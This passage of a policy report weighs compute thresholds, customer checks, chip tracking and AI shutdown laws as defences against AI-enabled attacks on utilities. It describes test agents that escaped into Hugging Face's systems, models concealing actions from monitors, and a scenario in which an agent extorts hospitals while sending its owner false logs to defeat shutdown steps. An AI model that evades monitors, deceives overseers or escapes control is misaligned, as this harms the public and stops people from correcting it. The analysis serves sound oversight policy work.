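The AI models most capable at hacking have so far come from developers with very large budgets. The AISI paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the most capable models in AISI's tests since 2023 have consistently been closed, meaning that the developer keeps their parameters private. But attackers don't always need the best model. A group trying to stay hidden in a hundred utilities would want the most capable model it could get. The same group might be able to stop a small town's pumps with a much older model, or with none, if a controller is exposed to the internet. Sastry and colleagues also warn that a specialised model can be dangerous without requiring much compute.

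Compute used for training is easy to detect. A typical AI data centre consumes as much electricity as 100,000 households, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium*. A server running a finished model uses about as much electricity as a few homes with the heating on.

Even when regulators can see a training run, they can't tell from it how dangerous the model will be. They can use the number of operations to decide that a model deserves testing, but not to determine whether it can write exploits or understand how a substation works.

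The argument for overseeing compute works best for agents that act without orders. The models that broke into companies during tests in 2026 all came from four large developers. A regulator who knew about those models in advance could have asked how the developers would isolate their tests. The argument works badly for a faulty forecasting tool in a control room, which a small company may have trained cheaply. States are an intermediate case, since they can train models in their own data centres unless other countries keep them from getting the chips.

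### One training run or 600,000 attacks

SB 1047, a California bill from 2024, applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Help Net Security reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, AISI's simulated company network, cost $168. At that rate, $100 million would pay for about 600,000 successful attacks on that network.

The amounts of computation give a similar ratio. Suppose the model uses a trillion parameters for each token. By the usual rule of thumb of two operations per parameter, the 73.1 million tokens of the median run would take about 1.5 × 10^20 operations. SB 1047's threshold for training was 10^26 operations, nearly 700,000 times as many. The bill also defined a large computing cluster as one that could perform at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster at that minimum could in theory do the attack's arithmetic in about 1.5 seconds.

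A real campaign would probably cost more, because a real network may have people defending it. If attackers made 100 attempts on each of 100 utilities at the same price per attempt, the 10,000 runs would cost $1.68 million, less than 2 per cent of the cost of the training run. Lloyd's put the cost of the whole fifty-generator attack in its scenario at several million dollars, so attackers with that budget could afford the compute.

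Attempts in other tests cost about the same or less. Britain's NCSC reported in March that a full attempt at a simulated company network cost about £65, according to *Sovereign by necessity?*. AISI found that runs on shorter hacking tasks cost around $10 on average and always less than $60.

This could change if the most effective attacks come to need far more inference. In *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, Withers (2025) expected the cost of running the most powerful AI to grow. Withers thought this could favour attackers, even though it might seem to help a government that controls compute. A defender has to pay for AI to check every system, while an attacker can spend the same money on a few promising targets.

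An attack looks much like any other work to a cloud provider. A customer rents a server and a model processes text for fifteen hours, as it might when checking a company's software for faults. Yeni Şafak reported that attackers who targeted a Mexican water utility in January used Claude to find the screens staff use to monitor the plant, but failed to get into the controls. Anthropic had a better chance of noticing this than a data-centre operator would, because a developer that runs its own model can examine what customers ask it to do.

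Regulators can use rules on training to identify a dangerous model before anyone misuses it, but those rules give them almost no information about the misuse itself. How much that matters depends on whether attackers can get the model and, if so, how soon.

### Compute thresholds in Europe and California

Under a compute threshold, developers add up the operations they use in training. They can legally exceed the threshold, but extra duties apply once they do.

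| | EU AI Act | California's SB 1047 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 operations, costing more than $100 million | More than 10^26 operations |
| Attacks on infrastructure | In the preamble's list of risks | Named in the definition of critical harm | Covered only as part of a broader definition |
| Duties for data centres | Developers must protect the physical infrastructure behind their models | Operators of large clusters must check customers | None |
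| Status | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Vetoed in 2024 | In force since 1 January 2026 |

In the EU, a model above the threshold is presumed to pose "systemic risk". The Commission can also designate an equally capable model below the threshold, and must update the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. The European Commission's *Recital 110*, part of the law's preamble, lists offensive hacking and the ability to interfere with critical infrastructure among these risks. Developers must assess and reduce such risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on, according to the European Commission's *Recital 115*.

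The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had only 36 people shortly before these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The EU has also postponed its rules for AI used inside critical infrastructure, which fit the faulty control-room tool much better, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

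SB 1047 dealt more directly with attacks on power and water. Its text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), defined critical harm to include mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It covered attacks that a model carried out and attacks for which a model gave precise instructions. At the $6 per person-hour that GovAI's estimate implies, a day without power for 3.5 million people would reach the $500 million threshold. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent such harm, hire outside auditors every year, and be able to shut their models down.

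Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed the milder SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The new law mainly requires disclosure. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and must send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. The duty to report on internal use would apply to models like those behind the 2026 break-ins, which the developers were still testing.

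For blackouts, though, the definitions in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) leave gaps. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage to property. Most of the cost of a blackout is lost output, so a very expensive one might not count unless it also hurt many people or wrecked equipment. The part on cyberattacks applies only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so a hacker who closely directs an AI agent could black out a city without meeting that condition.

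The law also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but most of the definition concerns injuries or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, except in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Under this definition, OpenAI might not have had to report the Hugging Face break-in, although the break-in was one of the clearest losses of control so far.

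### Why a fixed threshold goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months. After three years, matching a model that took 10^26 operations to train would take about 4.4 × 10^24, less than half the EU threshold. A new developer could then stay under the threshold while building a model that would once have been among the most dangerous in the world.

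Meanwhile, more ordinary models cross the EU threshold each year because developers spend more on training. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to a change. Raising the threshold would spare developers of unremarkable models and save work for those 36 staff, but it would also exempt more efficient models that might be just as dangerous.

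Another difficulty is that a model can improve through post-training, the further training that follows the main run. The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that it used the same base model as before and that every gain came from post-training. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, the model scored 84.5 per cent on a test of finding software flaws, just above Anthropic's Mythos 5. It was much weaker at turning flaws into working attacks, scoring 54.4 per cent on the ExploitBench test to Mythos 5's 78.0. Both the EU and California count post-training towards the threshold, but an official who looked only for giant new training runs could miss an improvement like this.

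Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one, creates a similar problem. Suppose a trillion-parameter model writes a trillion tokens of answers to train a model of 30 billion parameters. Writing the answers would take about 2 × 10^24 operations, and training the smaller model on them would take about 2 × 10^23. The total is less than a quarter of the EU threshold, even though the answers draw on a much larger training run that somebody else paid for. The EU's total includes the compute used for synthetic data and fine-tuning, according to the passage of the law reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, but it doesn't clearly include the stronger model's original training.

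The developer of the stronger model may notice a customer who asks for a trillion tokens of answers, and can close the account, but if the model is open-weight, nobody is placed to notice.

These problems make compute a poor measure of danger, but it may still be a useful first filter. Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use, but it can't test for dangerous abilities until it has a model. The EU can also designate models by ability, which is a sensible way to catch those a compute threshold misses, if the Commission has enough staff to find them. California's technology department must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The legislature also acknowledged in SB 53 that models behind the frontier might become dangerous and require further legislation.

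### Open-weight models

Oversight of compute can do little to control an open-weight model after its release, because the developer can't withdraw it and users can run it on their own hardware. *Sovereign by necessity?* concludes that autonomous intrusion into weakly defended company networks is no longer confined to a few closed models.

The delay between the best closed models and comparable open ones is short. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for hacking ability in October 2026, with GLM-5.3 as the strongest open model. AISI's July estimate was four to seven months, down from six to ten during most of 2025. The estimates used different tests and models, so October's higher figure doesn't show that the delay is growing.

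A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. AISI estimated in February that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, the leading models can complete tasks about 2.4 to 2.8 times as long as those that models six to seven months behind can complete. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2, Z.ai's previous model, was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The lag may also be longer for attacks on industrial systems, since the open-weight models in the Frenos study planned attacks much less reliably than the strongest frontier models.

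But open models are also improving quickly. In July, Kimi K3, another Chinese model, scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 per cent for the best earlier open-weight model. A month later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3's score of 54.4 per cent. Z.ai at first planned to give only selected security partners access to the model, in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By October, Epoch AI was using GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 per affected release.

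Uren (2026) argues in the newsletter Seriously Risky Business that such progress has made the debate over restricting Anthropic's Mythos moot. Uren reads a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as an admission that governments can no longer restrict AI's hacking capabilities to responsible users.

A delay of six months still has some value, because software companies can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything as good. AISI describes the delay as preparation time for defenders. The delay helps water and power companies less, because they are slow to install fixes.

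Open-weight models also provide one of the better arguments for overseeing training. A government can order the developer of a closed model to restrict access after release, but it can act on an open model only before release, so it needs to know by then that the model exists. But the leading open-weight models come from China. California can't make Z.ai publish a safety plan for a model that Z.ai doesn't offer there, and an attacker can download the model from anywhere. An agreement with China, or control over the chips that Chinese developers use, would reach those models more directly.

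### Know-your-customer rules

Some policymakers want companies that rent out computing power to identify their customers, as banks must. A know-your-customer rule would require a cloud provider to collect and check a customer's name, address and payment details, and to keep records for investigators. A stronger version would also require the provider to ask what the customer plans to do with the computing power.

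The California Legislature's *SB 1047* included the stronger version, which would have required operators of large clusters to assess whether a prospective customer intended to train a model covered by the bill. Operators would also have had to be able to shut down the resources used for such training, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. These duties would have applied only to clusters that could perform 10^20 operations per second, which would have taken roughly 50,000 to 100,000 of the leading chips of 2024, so they would not have covered an attacker's eight-chip server.

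In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large AI models that could be useful for malicious hacking. The rule would also have let the department restrict providers from serving particular foreign customers or countries. The identity checks would have applied beyond AI because the government was originally concerned about foreign hackers who rented American servers to hide where their attacks came from.

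The Biden administration left office without issuing a final rule. On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind the reporting of AI training. The identity checks were based on an order Trump had signed in January 2021, which the revocation left in place.

The identity checks were the more relevant of the two parts to attacks on utilities, because they would have applied to customers who rented a single server. They might deter criminals and would help investigators trace an attack. But hackers can use stolen accounts or register a company in someone else's name, and a state can do so with little effort. An attacker can also buy the hardware, or use a model through its developer's own service, where the cloud provider's customer is the developer, not the attacker. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the general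 performance of the best models within a year.

Checks would be more useful against someone trying to disturb the grid through rented chips. In the *Bit2Watt* simulation, the attacker needed 1,000 chips to disturb even a one-megawatt local grid. A provider could reasonably ask a new customer why they want that many, though a rule requiring such checks would need a much lower threshold than SB 1047's to cover that customer.

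### What monitoring would cost in privacy

Sastry and colleagues suggest that providers could monitor workloads without reading customers' data. A provider might record how many chips a customer uses, for how long, and how much traffic passes between them. Large training runs keep thousands of chips exchanging results for weeks, so a provider could often identify one from these records. But the records would show little about what a customer does with a finished model.

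To find attacks, someone would have to examine what customers ask models to do. Suppose a provider handles ten million AI agent jobs a month, ten of which are attacks. A monitor that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one innocent job in a thousand would raise about 10,000 false alarms. If each job came from a different customer, staff would have to look through the private work of about 1,100 innocent customers for each attacker they found. Many of the alarms would also be hard to judge, because security companies run legitimate tests that look like attacks.

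Sastry and colleagues warn that monitoring compute could threaten privacy, expose commercial secrets and give power to whoever controls the monitoring. The first safeguard they recommend is to exclude small-scale compute and monitor only industrial-scale use. That would protect most people and businesses from surveillance, but it would exempt the attacker's server. They acknowledge this gap and write that other approaches will probably be necessary for small-scale uses that pose major risks. A government could lower the threshold to catch attackers, but it would then be monitoring a large share of ordinary business computing, and would still miss anyone who runs a model at home.

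### Tracking chips and reaching foreign data centres

Sastry and colleagues also discuss an international register of AI chips, which would record who owns each chip and where it is. Governments could compare the register with what data centres report and investigate any large group of chips that had disappeared.

Location checks could make such a register harder to cheat. A trusted server sends a chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres from the server. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify the location of advanced AI chips that American companies export.

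The main purpose is to enforce export controls, which are meant to keep the best chips from countries such as China. These controls are also the main answer to the objection that dangerous training could move to foreign data centres. Most of those centres depend on the same few suppliers, so the United States and its allies have some influence over them. Withers recommends giving the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces the controls, enough resources to do so.

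Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that controls give countries and companies reasons to smuggle chips, evade the rules or develop their own supply. China is already producing AI chips. Every restriction that pushes a rival towards its own suppliers also makes later restrictions less effective. Even so, tracking chips could slow a state that needs tens of thousands of them to train a new model.

Oversight of compute would do much less to prevent attacks that use a finished model. A cluster at SB 1047's limit contains as many chips as roughly 6,000 to 12,500 eight-chip servers, and one such server might be enough for an attack. Customs officers who caught 99 per cent of smuggled chips would still miss far more than an attacker needs. Some proposed hardware limits have the same weakness. Manufacturers could restrict the connections between chips so that nobody could combine too many, or build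 chips that need approval from several parties before a very large training run. Neither measure would stop a single server from running an existing model.

### Moratoriums on building data centres

The most drastic of these proposals is to stop building AI data centres. In 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill that would halt new construction and upgrades across the United States until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation and explicitly ends the pause, according to WIBC's *Sanders and AOC Propose Nationwide AI Data Center Freeze*.

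The sponsors' conditions for ending the pause concern electricity bills, the environment, jobs, union labour and federal oversight of AI. Their case has little to do with attacks on infrastructure. Sanders did speak of a threat to "our very survival as human beings", but neither the Los Angeles Times nor WIBC mentions attacks on power or water among the sponsors' reasons. The data centres' effect on the grid comes up mainly as a matter of supply and price.

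The Los Angeles Times reported that the bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber and that most lawmakers of both parties rejected the idea. Senator John Fetterman, a Democrat, agreed with a warning that a moratorium would amount to surrender to China. The data-centre industry said a moratorium would eliminate hundreds of thousands of jobs and raise costs for families and small businesses.

A moratorium would be a slow and imprecise protection against AI-enabled attacks. It would leave existing data centres running, and an attacker could keep using the models they already host. It might delay the next generation of American models, giving utilities more time to fix their systems. But foreign developers would carry on, and American software companies might have less compute for finding flaws. A moratorium would help more directly with the voltage problem in Virginia, because it would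 limit the number of data centres that can disconnect at once. However, ride-through rules could reduce that risk without stopping construction.

The table estimates how much each measure would reduce the risk in the five main scenarios.

| Scenario | Compute thresholds | Know-your-customer rules | Chip tracking | Construction moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State attack | Little; states can train their own models or use open-weight ones | Little; states can use front companies or their own servers | Some; could slow a rival's training of new models | Little; rivals would keep building |
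| Criminal or terrorist attack | Some, for the months before open-weight models catch up | Some; renting anonymously gets harder and investigators get records | Very little; one server may be enough | Very little; existing models stay available |
| Agent acting without orders | Most, if regulators check how large developers test their models | Little; the developer is already a known customer | Little, except to find undeclared training sites | Some delay to new models, no effect on current ones |
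| Faulty AI installed by an operator | Little; the tool may be small | None | None | None |
| Data centres disturbing the grid | None | Some against deliberate manipulation, none against accidents | Very little | Some; fewer new sites, but existing ones remain sensitive |

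## Powers to shut down data centres and AI models

Compute thresholds, customer checks and chip tracking are meant to work before an attack begins, while a shutdown power is for emergencies in which an AI system is already causing harm. Legislators in Britain and the United States proposed such powers in 2026. The British proposal, amendment NC12 to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, would let a minister shut down a data centre or an AI system inside it. The American proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the homeland security secretary order a developer to stop its own model. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI regulation, supports both. It worked with the Labour MP Alex Sobel on the British text, according to its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*.

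### What the two texts say

*“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (NC12; Sobel, 2026) had the support of 11 MPs besides Sobel, including Conservatives. It would allow ministers to create a shutdown power through regulations, and it sets out what those regulations must contain. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (Lieu, 2026) would give the secretary emergency authority in the law itself but leave many of the developers' duties to later rules.

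| | NC12 (UK) | AI Kill Switch Act (US) |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the order | The data centre's operator | The company that offers the model |
| What the order can stop | A whole data centre, or an AI system available to many people in the UK or to essential services | One account, all access to the model, or the model itself |
| Trigger | Reasonable grounds to believe that such a system has helped to compromise an important computer system | A finding that a "covered incident" has occurred |
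| Harm threshold | A reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to infrastructure, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to life | At least 10 deaths or $100 million of damage for unintended conduct; no minimum for three other kinds of incident |
| Technical duties | Install shutdown equipment and a secure line to the minister; hold regular exercises | Be able to suspend accounts and shut down the model; report incidents within 15 days |
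| Penalties | A criminal offence, with no stated penalty; officials may close premises or turn off systems | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order |
| Appeals | High Court, which can order compensation | The secretary within 48 hours; a federal appeals court within 60 days |
| Report to legislators | Within seven days, followed by a debate | Required, with no deadline |

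The American threshold of $100 million is fairly low for a blackout. Cutting power to about 700,000 people for a day would reach it, at the $6 per person-hour implied by GovAI's estimate. The 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid would have fallen well short.

The three other kinds of incident are interfering with a lawful instruction to shut down, hiding something from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. None of them has to cause harm. A widely used model that once concealed an action from its monitor could trigger an order, though the secretary's response would have to be proportionate. The British threshold is much higher, because every emergency has to involve a catastrophic risk.

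The American bill covers AI systems whose training compute would cost more than $100 million at market prices. It applies only if the company also offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the revenue requirement could exempt a model in its first year, since it would have earned nothing the year before. The secretary has to update the definitions within 90 days of the law's passage, so officials could close the gap quickly. Open-weight models would be harder to cover, because no company can switch off the copies.

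The British proposal, NC12, gives operators a narrower right of appeal than Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* suggests. The article says operators would get as much notice as possible and could challenge a proposed shutdown in the High Court. But the text requires notice only of action that officials have already taken, and only when they stepped in because they suspected an operator of breaking the rules. NC12 gives an operator that obeys an order no specific right of appeal and no route to compensation. The operator would have to rely on the courts' general power to review ministers' decisions.

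### Whether NC12 reaches an unreleased model

Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, said that NC12 would also help if the government believed someone was developing superintelligent AI in Britain. NC12's wording mostly doesn't support this claim.

An emergency exists under NC12 only if an AI system "used or deployed" by a data centre has caused or contributed to a compromise. A system counts as used or deployed if it has been made available to a substantial number of individuals in the UK, or to providers and operators of essential services. A model still in training or internal testing normally meets neither condition. If such a model escaped and broke into a water company, the minister could not shut down the model or the data centre.

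The duties on operators are wider than the power they are meant to support, because they also cover data centres used for training. The owner of a training site would have to install shutdown equipment that the minister could not use until the developer released the model. ControlAI also points out that the amendment mentions superintelligence, but this only affects what ministers must discuss in a report every six months.

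There are partial ways around the problem. A developer that gave a few power companies early access to a model would have made it available to essential services. A minister might also argue that the internal and public versions of a model are one system, though a court might disagree. It would be simpler to redraft the clause to cover any model that a developer is training or testing in a British data centre.

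The requirement that a compromise already exists is less restrictive. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026), a list of changes for debate in the House of Lords, gives the Bill's definition of a compromise, which includes anything that enables unauthorised access to a system. That definition probably applies to NC12, so a stolen password or a hidden way into a power company's network could be enough. The minister would not have to wait for a blackout, but would still need grounds to believe that an AI system had helped cause the compromise and that the danger was catastrophic.

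### Whether the American bill covers the cases behind it

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office, says the bill addresses that break-in and another case, in which the Commerce Department used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models with advanced hacking skills. The published text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in, so the break-in can't have influenced the drafting, though it may have influenced when the bill was introduced.

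This may explain why the text fits the case poorly. It covers an incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it or trying to make it misbehave. OpenAI was running a hacking test when its agents got out.

The government could argue that the exemption ended when the agents reached the internet. The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing in a controlled environment, and OpenAI no longer controlled the environment. The agents' actions on Hugging Face's servers were also outside the test in the ordinary sense.

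OpenAI's lawyers could reply that the exemption also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. If red-teaming is structured testing in a controlled environment, "other structured testing" may well include testing in an uncontrolled one. The bill would then exempt every major break-in of 2026 that the developers disclosed, since all of them happened during tests. The government's reading seems closer to what the sponsors wanted, but Congress could remove the doubt by exempting only conduct that stays inside the test environment.

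Even if the bill had applied, it would probably have done little about the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in only on 20 July. With 15 days to report it, the company could have waited until 4 August, long after the break-in was over.

The Anthropic case fits even less well. The secretary can issue an emergency order only after a covered incident, and a model's skill at hacking does not count as one. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that supports the bill, says it would let the government act when a model "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". But the bill mentions credible risks in the part about what developers must be technically able to do, not the part that lets the secretary give orders. As drafted, the bill would not replace the export law in a case like Anthropic's.

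### What happened to the proposals

The Bill left the House of Commons without Sobel's clause. In early September Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, tried to add a similar power in the Lords. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* quotes him as wanting to halt a "runaway system before it can compromise our critical national infrastructure". Doing so would require a power to act earlier than NC12 allows.

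The government rejected the idea on 11 September. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", and that blocking access to models in the UK would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. The government also said companies were responsible for making their products safe, and that the Bill would already improve data centre security.

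A British minister can't close a data centre in Virginia, and an attacker abroad can use a model without relying on a British server. But Sobel's and Clement-Jones's arguments don't depend on turning off AI everywhere. If an agent is attacking hospitals from a data centre in Slough, closing that data centre could help even if the same model is still running in ten other countries. Still, Britain would rarely be able to use the power, because so many of the AI services it uses are foreign.

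Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, told ITPro that emergency powers were necessary but solved only half the problem, because foreign governments and companies could already cut off services that Britain depends on. Civo sells a British alternative, so it could benefit from this argument. MPs had already voted 255 to 77 against a new clause requiring a strategy on foreign technology, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

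Ministers were seeking a different power through their own amendments in the Lords, which would let them order companies that provide essential services to stop using a supplier's products on national security grounds, even if the supplier is abroad. They would have to consider the order necessary and proportionate, but they could act on a risk that "could arise", before anything had gone wrong. A minister could probably use this power to make British water companies stop using a foreign AI model. That would help if a model in a control room was dangerous, but it would not stop an outside agent from breaking in.

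It would also be fairly slow. Parliament would normally have to approve regulations specifying which companies could receive such orders, although ministers could make urgent regulations first and seek approval within 28 days. Each order would have to allow a reasonable time to comply.

The government's position softened in October. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), announced that officials were planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm. He said the government was considering how the Bill could deal better with loss of control, including by identifying near misses. A week later, the government tabled an amendment on AI security incidents, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes as a way to learn how such incidents happen and prevent them from recurring.

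Commentators disagree about how strong this amendment is. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as giving very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a power to gather information after an AI agent causes an incident through a "loss of oversight or control", and notes that reporting near misses would be voluntary. Miller also says that when an MP asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister replied that he might have to write to her. A power to gather information could help prevent the next incident, but it would not give a minister legal authority to stop an agent.

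MPs debated the amended Bill in late November, and it had not become law by the start of December. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants countries to agree that people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong "and step in". His government has so far declined to give itself the power to order a shutdown.

In the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act remains a bill. Senator Rand Paul has objected to a separate proposal, the AI Emergency Button Act.

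### Whether anyone could carry out an order

A minister or secretary with the legal power to order a shutdown would still need someone able to carry it out. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University paper published on 28 October, examines this problem in the United States and describes six steps for stopping an AI system that has escaped control. Cutting the electricity is the last step because it is the least precise and most costly.

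| Step | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor the agent | Developer, or company using the model | The agent hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Disconnect it and cancel its logins | Developer or cloud provider | It has logins that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on computers the developer doesn't control |
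| 4. Shut down the data centre | Its operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force others to cut its network connections | Internet and data-centre companies | There are many connections, one missed path is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6. Cut power from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent has computers abroad |

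The AI Kill Switch Act focuses on steps 2 and 3. According to DW, its "switch" would be a set of technical processes that a company disables or slows down. NC12 focuses on step 4. Its secure line and regular exercises would help if an operator was hard to reach, and its power to send in officials would help if the operator refused.

Colgan and colleagues think cutting power would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system on hardware that someone can identify. If the danger threatened civilisation, officials might ignore legal obstacles. In their example, a medium-sized company licenses a leading model, trains it further for hacking work and runs it in rented data centre space. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into the systems of a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and demands payments disguised as consulting fees. It sends its owner false logs, so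 the owner's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The original developer can't shut it down because the licence gave the developer no control over the modified agent.

Neither proposal would deal well with this example. Under the American bill, the company running the agent would probably fall outside the definition, because it earns too little and may not offer the agent to anyone else. The developer would be covered, but it has no way to shut the agent down. Under NC12, the order would rightly go to the data centre, if it was in Britain. But the company hasn't made its agent available to a substantial number of people or to essential services, so this would not legally count as an emergency, even though the agent had broken into hospitals. A know-your-customer check would not have flagged the company either, because it is a real business with a verified account.

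Officials would then have to persuade the owner or the data-centre operator to act, or go to court. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power fast enough. They consider the courts the realistic route when companies don't act voluntarily, and the electricity grid "at best a weak backstop". They think current policy proposals focus too much on who should decide and too little on how to carry out the decision. The duties NC12 places on operators are a partial exception, but they are not part of American law.

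Cutting the power, their sixth step, would often fail even with clear legal authority. Data centres would switch to backup power, as those in Virginia did, and they commonly have enough fuel for a day or more. GPT-6.2 Astra usually needed less time than that to take over AISI's Zero Energy network, so an agent could carry out a whole attack of that kind after the utility had cut the power. Officials would also have to stop the generators, which requires access to the site, and with that access they could turn off the servers directly.

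Cutting off several large sites at once could also disturb the grid, as the sudden loss of demand in Virginia did in July 2026. With a few minutes' warning from the government, a utility could reduce generation to match.

Colgan and colleagues point out that failures of the six steps are connected, because a capable system could deceive the people who would order a shutdown or tamper with the computers they would use. As an invented example, suppose that each of the first five steps has a 20 per cent chance of failing. If the failures were independent, all five would fail about once in 3,000 emergencies. But suppose instead that step 1 fails 20 per cent of the time and that, when it does, an agent able to hide also defeats the other four half the time. All five would then fail in one emergency in ten. Adding more steps therefore helps little if the same deception can defeat them all.

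Developers are trying to make the early steps faster. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". An automatic procedure might have stopped OpenAI's test on 27 June, which continued despite an alarm. Axios adds that powerful AI systems run on many computers, so unplugging one machine would not shut them down. Companies are therefore combining ways to detect an agent, stop it and shut down the resources it needs.

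Companies may also be reluctant to use a shutdown switch when doing so costs them money. *Can we just pull the plug?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the danger of superhuman AI, argues that developers have repeatedly found reasons to dismiss warning signs instead of taking models offline. A legal order with fines of $20 million a day would address that reluctance. After 25 days, the fines would equal the annual revenue of a company that only just met the American bill's revenue test. Fines don't help if the developer has lost control, or if the agent can copy itself to other computers faster than officials can find it. Colgan and colleagues accept that pulling the plug is unlikely to work in the second case.

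### What else would stop working

A shutdown can itself interrupt essential services. *Securing the Stack* (2026), a report by the American Security Project, a Washington think tank, says that American government, defence and infrastructure systems increasingly depend on AI. It calls the continuity of computing a national security priority and warns that data centre interruptions can put vital national functions at risk.

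The harm a shutdown causes depends on what officials turn off. Suspending one customer's account affects that customer and perhaps the people it serves. Stopping a popular model in every data centre where it runs affects every hospital and utility that uses it. Closing a data centre affects all its customers, including many that don't use AI. Many large services can move to another site when a data centre fails, which would protect patients but might also keep a dangerous AI agent running.

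Utilities that use AI only to advise their staff, as most grid operators still do, should be able to manage without it for a few days. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to gradually replace staff, which would make shutdowns increasingly dangerous. A utility whose staff had forgotten how to run the plant by hand might have to choose between keeping a faulty model running and losing control of the plant.

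NC12 sets a high threshold for the emergency but doesn't require the minister to estimate the harm of a shutdown, try a smaller measure first, or warn the data centre's customers. The regulations could add these duties. The American bill requires the company to warn users as far as practicable. Officials writing the rules must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure and whether users could move to a backup or an earlier version of the model. The bill doesn't repeat that requirement for emergency orders, which only have to be proportionate to the incident.

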